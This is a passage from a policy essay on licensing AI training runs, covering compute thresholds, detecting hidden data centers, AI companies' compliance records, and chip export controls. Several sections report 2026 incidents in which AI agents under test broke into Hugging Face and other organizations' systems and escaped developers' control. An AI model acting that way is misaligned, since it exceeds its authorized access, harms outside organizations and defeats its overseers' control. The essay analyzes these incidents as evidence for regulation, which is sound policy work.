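|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10 MW | 10²⁶ | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 3.3 MW | 1.7×10²⁵ | 1.7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 1.1 MW | 2.8×10²⁴ | 280 kW |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 370 kW | 4.6×10²³ | 46 kW |
| 4 | 1.2×10²⁴ | 120 kW | 7.7×10²² | 8 kW |

At the threefold rate, a site that analysts can recognize in satellite images shrinks in four years to fit in a shipping container or two. At the sixfold rate, the site shrinks in that time until it uses about as much power as a home car charger. Better chips would shrink it further, and cheaper chips would let more people afford one.

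Published estimates of the annual improvement vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite image recognition, where training a model of the same quality took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The threefold column is close to their central estimate, and the sixfold column is slightly above the top of their range.

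After four years, reaching the same performance would take about a tenth of the original computation at the slow end of the range and less than a seven-hundredth at the fast end. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, using data up to 2023, so their figures may not apply to the abilities that worry regulators, such as hacking or helping to design a weapon.

Even at the slow end, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about a fixed capability. If the legal threshold stays at 10²⁶, a developer can reproduce last year's model below it and become an out-of-scope actor, like Marlow. If the government lowers the threshold to cover such developers, it has to look for ever smaller sites. The chip locks might also arrive too late, because five and a half years of progress at a threefold annual rate would cut the computation needed for today's capabilities by a factor of about 420.

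Supporters of licensing can reply that the threshold need only cover the newest capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly more than tripling each year. If developers use that capacity for training, the most advanced runs will remain easy to see even as older capabilities become cheap to develop.

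Under this approach, licensing would delay unlicensed developers. Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous capability by using a 1,000 MW site for five months. The computation needed would have to fall a hundredfold before a 10 MW site could do the same. That would take about four years at the threefold rate and two and a half at the sixfold rate, or less if chips also improved. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "a few years" is therefore reasonable. They treat the delay as a weakness, but it might be the main benefit. Software companies could use the time to repair flaws that the new model can find, and Congress could require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders.

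But defenses may not catch up with new capabilities. Companies can often fix a software flaw within weeks, though many users are slow to install the fix. Protecting a population against an engineered virus takes much longer, and preparations for one virus may not work against another. If the danger is a system that escapes human control, nobody can say with confidence what an adequate defense would be. Defenders also have to catch up again with each new capability, so even if they usually do so in time, they could still fail in a case that matters.

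The delay could also be shorter than the table suggests. If a licensed developer published its model's weights or a thief stole them, other people could use the capability immediately. Ansari points out that further training an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, and that models can perform better when they use more computation on each answer. A threshold based on the original training run misses both kinds of improvement.

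Licensing is therefore more useful against dangers that people can fix quickly, such as software flaws, than against dangers with no known defense. A four-year delay only postpones the second kind unless someone uses the time to find a defense.

### How much surveillance it would take

Enforcement may require the extraordinary powers that Narayanan and Kapoor warned of, depending on the size of the sites the government is looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. That was probably an undercount, and the number has presumably grown, but restaurant inspectors in a large city visit many more places than that. Installing meters at these data centers and asking cloud providers about their biggest customers would resemble ordinary industrial regulation.

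At 100 kilowatts, the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. The authorities would have to examine the power records of supermarkets, hospitals and offices to find a few illegal sites, and most of their suspicions would be wrong.

The strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Its measures include interviews, sting operations against people who buy chips illegally, and checks on where AI researchers work. These might well find evaders that satellites miss, but they would also put many people under suspicion because of their profession. Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept such a treaty only if concern about AI is already widespread.

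Some of the technical methods are less intrusive. A power meter doesn't reveal what a model is learning, and a cloud provider can count chip-hours without reading a customer's files. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out through the chips. These limits would protect small laboratories and ordinary businesses, but they would exempt the small sites that matter most once a dangerous capability can be developed with few chips.

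Chip locks reduce the need to search buildings but give great power to whoever issues the licenses. A government could use the locks to shut down a critic's computers or favor companies it liked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve its rules and permanently allowing some small or harmless uses. Countries that import their chips may still object to letting foreign governments decide whether their data centers can operate.

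For the largest runs, the detection methods available in 2026 are probably worth the intrusion, since they involve few sites and little personal information. The case for using them weakens steadily as the licensing threshold falls. A licensing law could forbid the authorities in advance to search for sites below a certain size, but Congress would then have to accept that older capabilities will eventually escape the license requirement.

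## How AI developers have treated voluntary and binding duties

The best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI and Google, are easy for governments to find because they have offices, customers and lobbyists. Governments have been asking them to accept outside scrutiny since 2023, and their responses are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether AI companies would apply for a license. A company that refuses a voluntary request might still obey a law, since refusing is lawful. Ignoring a legal duty is better evidence of how a company would treat a licensing rule.

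### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

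The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The researchers gave a point only when they found public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose. They also acknowledge that the commitment is a poor fit for some of the companies, which largely don't develop models. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so it couldn't tell which companies had undisclosed protections and which had none either.

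The scores don't show that the promises changed anyone's behavior, because OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without taking on any duties for its next model. The September version closed that gap for the companies that joined later by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

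The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60 percent. They are also among the companies most likely to need a license for a large training run. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of licensing, although big companies have more staff to write the public documents that earned points.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China, Samsung of South Korea and Mistral of France, as well as the main American developers. Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, counting a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI, which published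 its final version that August. Because the promise set a deadline and required a public document, outsiders could at least see which companies were late.

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks if the developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that its staff could see what the models could do. This is considerable cooperation from companies with no legal duty to provide it, but the number of evaluations doesn't show how often they cooperated. That also depends on how many models they released without CAISI testing.

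In June 2026, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* relayed a *New York Times* report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and that the administration was pressing it by email to sign one. Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April, said it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

After the export controls on Anthropic's models earlier that month, Meta had reason to think that the administration might retaliate against a company that displeased it. High participation under such pressure is weak evidence of what developers would do if they felt free to refuse. It does suggest that the large American companies respond to threats from their own government, which a licensing law would require.

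Nobody outside the government and the companies can measure participation in the voluntary federal framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, or tell whether a company has broken its commitments, because the terms are secret. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but it didn't release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

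The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but the administration has announced dates for it. In December, officials met with six signatories: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" for an independent board committee to review their compliance by then.

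Microsoft and Amazon were not at the meeting. They may have declined to sign or may never have received an invitation, so their absence isn't evidence of resistance. The accord will be easier to assess in February if the companies say which auditors they hired and what they let them examine.

### Refusing the European code

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

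Both companies must still comply with the AI Act despite their refusals, because it applies to every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market. The code only offers an agreed way of showing compliance. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that all providers must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. So xAI needs a copyright policy even though it rejected the code's copyright chapter, and Meta has to satisfy the regulator by some means other than the code.

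Meta's refusal of the code is poor evidence that it would break a licensing law by not applying, because the code was only one route to compliance. The refusal does show that a large developer will reject terms it finds too burdensome when it has a lawful alternative. A licensing law would offer fewer alternatives: Meta could stay below the threshold, move the work to another country or give it up.

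### The first use of Europe's powers

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two sets. One set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

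The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies closely resemble the non-applicant because they had stayed away from the regulator, but the regulator wrote to them anyway. They now have to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with European copyright rules. The Commission can fine a company that gives false or incomplete information, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate.

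The AI Office could identify these companies because their models were on the market and the missing summaries were publicly visible. It couldn't find a secret model this way. Some of the companies may not have broken the law yet, since the act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. Still, more than 30 companies neither published a document nor joined an informal conversation. Publishing a summary is a much lighter burden than waiting for a license, so some companies would probably miss licensing deadlines too, if only through disorganization.

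The AI Office has had more trouble with the best-known developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), it was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, and lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches.

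The difficulty probably arises because the act regulates models on the European market, and a developer may be testing a model it has never sold. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in its July incident. If the act doesn't cover such a model, its developer is out of scope while the model stays in the laboratory, however dangerous the tests are. A license for training runs would close this gap, because the developer would need it before it had a model to sell.

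The Commission was still gathering facts in late November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The newsletter also summarizes an open letter from several advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter urged EU leaders to make sure the act is fully enforced, with the Commission's questions followed by model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

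The letter also criticized the act for making its most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Licensing would have the same problem. If the regulator learns the size of a training run only from the developer, a dishonest developer can report a number just below the compute threshold. The letter proposed that the EU build the capacity to verify such claims itself.

### California and New York

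California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

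On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But his two claims rest on broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

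The suit bears on the objection's third premise, that nothing else reaches those who don't apply, though it is little evidence of how well developers obey SB 53. Unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to all businesses, so a state could use them against an AI developer that had never filed a form with any regulator. Their weakness is that lawsuits usually come after the harm, and California acted four months after the attack.

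The penalties are also small. California has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the total would be $80 million. A court might count the violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either of these could matter far more than the fines.

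Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI calls its efforts since July extensive and transparent, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot without providing what an investigator asked for.

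New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state, which California's SB 53 does not. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers that operate in New York must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. Like SB 53, the act defines a large developer as one with more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and over $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a company can't avoid it by having its headquarters in another state.

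The act will also make developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), large developers will have to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That requirement covers unreleased models that may fall outside the European act.

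New York can take action against a company that never registers, but how it would do so is still unclear, and a spokesperson declined to explain. According to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, the attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

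The registration list will be most useful if New York compares it with other information, such as news of large training runs and companies' reported revenues. Officials could then look for companies missing from the list, much as the AI Office looked for missing summaries. But the revenue test leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's, since a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not have to register. It would still have to publish a basic report on each frontier model it deployed and notify the state of critical incidents.

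### Filing in China

China has the closest thing to a working pre-approval rule for AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can hold back a service that doesn't satisfy them, so in practice companies wait for permission, even though the process is called "filing". Much of the assessment concerns political content rather than the catastrophic risks that Western proposals emphasize.

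Many companies have applied. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national process, 238 of them that year. In 2024, companies also used a simpler process to register 105 software applications with local authorities, each using an already approved model.

Regulators have also acted against services that didn't apply. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, took action against more than 3,500 AI products. Its targets included services that had skipped the filing process, but also tools for faking people's faces and voices, so it is uncertain how many of the 3,500 were unregistered. If even a tenth were, they would outnumber all the services that completed the national process in 2024.

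These figures support both sides of the argument. Hundreds of companies applied, although the process is slow and intrusive, and many others evidently launched without permission. The authorities could reach some of these because public services find their users through app stores and websites, which the government can pressure. The rule doesn't apply to a company or research institute that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so it provides little evidence about whether a government could enforce a license to train models. The Chinese state also has much more control over business and the internet than a democracy would accept, so companies might comply less with an American rule that had the same wording.

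### Where danger has appeared

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved companies that would have found it very hard to avoid a license, which counts against the objection's second premise, that the dangerous actors don't apply. MeriTalk summarizes what the companies disclosed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and accessed four other services. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in separate incidents. One of Meta's models hacked another company after an error in a test's setup.

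All three companies had made the 2023 commitments and ranked in the top six in Wang and colleagues' scoring. OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting the government test unreleased models. All three are large, conspicuous businesses that train some of the world's most capable models, so almost any plausible licensing threshold would cover them. Nobody at these companies appears to have intended the intrusions, so they resemble Massengill, the drug company that poisoned its customers through carelessness, more than the malicious actor the objection describes.

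The incidents refute the second premise as a general claim, because some of the danger comes from companies that already deal with regulators and would probably apply for a license. Even so, a license might not have prevented the intrusions. They happened during testing, so a rule requiring approval only before release would have applied too late. A license for training could have set conditions on how a developer tests its models, but reviewers would have had to recognize that the test environments were unsafe, which the companies' own experts had failed to do.

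The disclosures can't establish that most of the danger comes from the leading developers, though a supporter of licensing might draw that conclusion. The companies whose incidents become known are the ones that look for incidents and report them. For example, the figure of more than 80 cases at OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself.

Suppose one company has 100 incidents, notices 80 and reports them all. Another has 300, notices 30 because it monitors its models less closely, and reports none. The public record would show 80 incidents at the first company and none at the second, though the second had three times as many. A criminal group or a secret government project would resemble the second company, with even less reason to report.

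Some evidence doesn't depend on a developer's honesty, because organizations can notice when they have been hacked. If unknown developers had caused many intrusions as serious as the one at Hugging Face, some victims would probably have come forward. But victims often can't tell who attacked them, and they may not be able to tell an AI agent from a skilled human, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that hidden developers are harmless.

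The first serious incidents would appear at the largest companies even if smaller ones are less careful, because few other developers have had models capable of breaking into a well-defended system. That will change as training costs fall. So although the incidents of 2026 are good evidence about who was dangerous that year, they may be a poor guide to 2030.

Enforcement could make the record even less reliable. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's count of its own failures to argue that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. He is entitled to do so, but other developers may conclude that counting incidents carefully creates evidence against them. Reporting deadlines counter that incentive only if a company thinks someone else might reveal an incident it conceals. New York will let the public report suspected incidents directly to the office that enforces the RAISE Act,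 which gives employees and victims a way to expose a developer that reports nothing.

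## Whether licensing moves the work to those who do not apply

The objection's fourth premise is that licensing unfairly burdens those who apply, much as a developer that counts its incidents may be sued while a less careful one escapes notice. Some critics go further and argue that this burden moves dangerous work to people who never ask permission, which could make licensing worse than no rule at all. Two balloon projects, one that sought approval and one that didn't, are a useful test of that claim.

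### Two balloon projects

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with fine particles in the stratosphere. David Keith and Frank Keutsch of Harvard University designed SCoPEx, an experiment to measure how such particles behave. According to the Keutsch Group website, a balloon with propellers would stir a volume of air about 1 km long and 100 meters wide, add gases or particles to it, and move through it to take measurements. The team hoped to help identify particles that do less harm to the ozone layer.

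Harvard set up an external advisory committee for the project in 2019 (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). The team planned a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021 to test the balloon's steering, power and communications without releasing any particles. The researchers promised not to fly unless the committee recommended it. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected (Kahn and Levien, *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, 2021). The committee recommended consulting the public in Sweden first. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation then decided not to launch the balloon as planned (The Jakarta Post, *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled*, 2021). The researchers suspended the project in August 2023 without ever having flown the balloon, and Keutsch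 announced in March 2024 that he had given the project up.

Make Sunsets, an American startup founded in 2022, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulfur dioxide from balloons on its customers' behalf. It made its first launches in Baja California without notifying the Mexican government or getting its consent. In January 2023, Mexico announced that it would not allow such experiments. The announcement, *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (Government of Mexico, 2023), reports that the company said it didn't know the results because it had neither monitored nor recovered the balloons. The company stopped its launches in Mexico, according to *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (de la Garza, 2023), but continued them in the United States.

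American officials noticed Make Sunsets in 2023, but the Environmental Protection Agency didn't demand information from it under the Clean Air Act until April 2025. By then the company had made more than 124 releases, and the agency didn't know where it launched its balloons or got its sulfur dioxide. The agency gave the company 30 days to answer, while still evaluating whether the act covered it. In 2026 the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said that a larger release would be a clearer violation, and that the one company releasing particles was "doing almost none of it" (The Lion's *'Terrible idea'*). Make Sunsets was still operating that December, with $527,318 in cash and monthly revenue of $10,328, according to company figures in Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

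The two projects fit the fourth premise well. Harvard's researchers asked for advice, spent years on consultation and couldn't even test their balloon's steering, while Make Sunsets didn't ask and went on to claim 213 releases. But this is weak evidence that review moved the work from one to the other. The Harvard researchers wanted measurements, which Make Sunsets wasn't collecting in Mexico. The company's founders could have sold cooling credits just as easily if the Harvard balloon had flown, and a successful flight might have helped them find customers.

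The company's releases have also been tiny. Biermann (2023) reports that it planned to release between 10 and 500 grams of sulfur dioxide on each flight in January 2023. If all 213 balloons had carried 500 grams, the total would be about 107 kilograms. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, released roughly 15 million tonnes. The careless company's releases were therefore far less dangerous than those critics of licensing usually have in mind.

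Neither project was subject to a clear licensing law. The Harvard team had voluntarily agreed to seek its committee's approval, and Make Sunsets may have been outside the scope of any licensing rule. The committee asked for a delay but never rejected the experiment, and the launch company withdrew. Local opposition and the company's withdrawal probably did more to stop the balloon flight than the team's duty to seek approval.

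Stardust Solutions, a private company, is a better candidate for displaced work. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the company announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for particles to reflect sunlight. By then, opposition had stopped several university-led experiments. If investors funded the company because universities couldn't proceed, the burden of consultation shifted research toward a secretive business. But its founders say they acted because the planet was warming so fast, and they might have done the same even if SCoPEx had succeeded.

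### License costs at home

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, applied the argument to AI in May 2023, the same week Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Its *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argues that OpenAI could easily afford a license because it already had billions of dollars behind it, while a startup with a better product might stay small to avoid the cost of compliance.

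Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* lists further harms from concentration. If all employers screened job applicants with the same model, someone rejected by one might be rejected by all. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say to millions of people. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

The incumbents' advantage depends on the compute threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips takes about five months, or roughly 35 million chip-hours, and costs about $70 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and applying for a license costs $5 million, the application would add about 7 percent to the cost of the smallest run the rule covers. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the smallest covered run would cost $700,000, and the application would cost about seven times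 as much as the training.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend. This is plausible only if the licensing threshold is high. A government that keeps lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper will therefore increasingly favor incumbents, unless it also makes the review cheaper or pays for it.

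It is less clear that these costs would push developers to work illegally. The startup that Americans for Prosperity describes obeys the law by staying small, so it is an out-of-scope actor or an abstainer. Others might become evaders, but a startup usually needs investors, customers and rented computers, which are hard to get for a project that has to stay secret. None of the binding AI rules described earlier requires approval for a training run, so nobody has been able to measure how many developers would evade such a requirement.

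### Developers in other countries

A foreign developer can avoid an American license much more easily, by staying abroad. An American rule on training would not cover a Chinese company that trains its models in China. Americans for Prosperity warned that licensing would let China close the gap with the United States. An American developer could also move its work abroad, as William Halford did when he took his vaccine trial to St Kitts, though a large data center is harder to move than a vaccine trial.

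A supporter of licensing can reply that slowing the leaders also slows the developers who copy them. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and train models on the outputs of the leaders' models. A rule that binds only the leaders would then indirectly restrain foreign developers who copy them.

The lag between leaders and followers is a partial test of this reply. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. A similar comparison in January 2026 found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates don't cover models released later in 2026, and benchmarks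 may miss weaknesses that matter in practice.

A steady lag is consistent with the followers copying the leaders, but also with them working independently at the same pace after starting seven months late. The difference matters a lot once the leaders slow down. The table shows how long followers would take to erase a seven-month lead if they normally progress as fast as the leaders. In the last column, half of the followers' progress depends on the leaders, so that half slows when the leaders do.

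| What the rule does to the leaders | Leaders' pace | Followers work independently | Half of followers' progress is copied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adds a two-month wait to each yearly model | 86% | 49 months | 98 months |
| Halves their pace | 50% | 14 months | 28 months |
| Stops them completely | 0% | 7 months | 14 months |

Under a license with a two-month review, the United States would take at least four years to lose its lead, even if its developers did nothing useful while they waited. A pause could end that lead in seven months. The criticism that a licensing country only slows itself is therefore much more convincing when applied to a pause than to a quick review. If followers only copied the leaders, they would never overtake them.

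Open-weight models cause a different problem. The calculation about hidden sites suggested that an unlicensed developer with a small hidden site might need two and a half to four years to reproduce a dangerous capability. But if a foreign company publishes a comparable model after seven months, anyone can download it, so the delay lasts only seven months. Congress could forbid American websites to host the file, but copies would be available elsewhere.

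The delay therefore depends on the fastest foreign developer that publishes its weights. Congress can't forbid a company in China to publish them, but the United States has some influence over how many chips that company can get.

### Selling chips on conditions

Belfield proposes using this influence to bring other countries into a licensing system. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI developers. A foreign company that wanted the chips would have to accept oversight from its own government. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of product controlled by nuclear exporters has between six and 59 manufacturers. His plan assumes the best models will keep needing more computation. He accepts that better algorithms,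 or training spread across many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

The US Commerce Department announced a similar scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in between had national quotas. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that a company from one of these countries could get more than six times its country's ordinary quota if the department certified the company. To qualify, a company had to review its compliance with export rules and its business with embargoed countries. The rule therefore made access conditional, but the conditions weren't those of an AI safety license. The department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

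Ordinary export controls are also a form of pre-approval, because a seller needs a license before it ships a controlled chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would deny licenses for certain chips bound for China and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers must keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

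*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it later halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If the approved chips were about as fast as an H100, they could have carried out 88 of the five-month training runs at once. The sellers in this case followed the rule by applying, and better detection of evasion does not prevent sales that a government approves.

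Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in other countries. In a January 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it was for American companies such as Microsoft, but he attributed a lot to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This is better evidence of displacement than the two balloon projects, because the same companies did in Malaysia what they could no longer easily do at home.

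Whether the rentals were legal is disputed. A rule from October 2023 forbade exporting the chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting. BIS now says the rule always covered rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' blog post in The National Law Review, mocks that claim. If BIS is right, the companies were evaders for three years and it did little about them; otherwise, they were out-of-scope actors using a gap the government had left open.

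### Megaspeed and the rental rule

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took it over in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

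Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before the government acted. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell to them and should expect a refusal. By then, Megaspeed was at the center of a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive had briefly lost his job, so publicity may have contributed more to the listing than the investigation did. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing omits a provision needed to cover chips made in Taiwan. BIS rejects that reading, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that another rule already covers such chips wherever they are made.

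The case shows that a supplier can act as a gatekeeper faster than the state can. But a late ban on new sales doesn't remove the equipment Megaspeed already has.

A rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026, tries to close the rental route. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also covers customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center's operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign.

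At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about six months to reach 10²⁵. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than the limit from each of several data centers, but the rule would count them as a single site if the company joined them together for one training run. The rule therefore does more to prevent the largest runs than the smaller ones that matter as algorithms improve.

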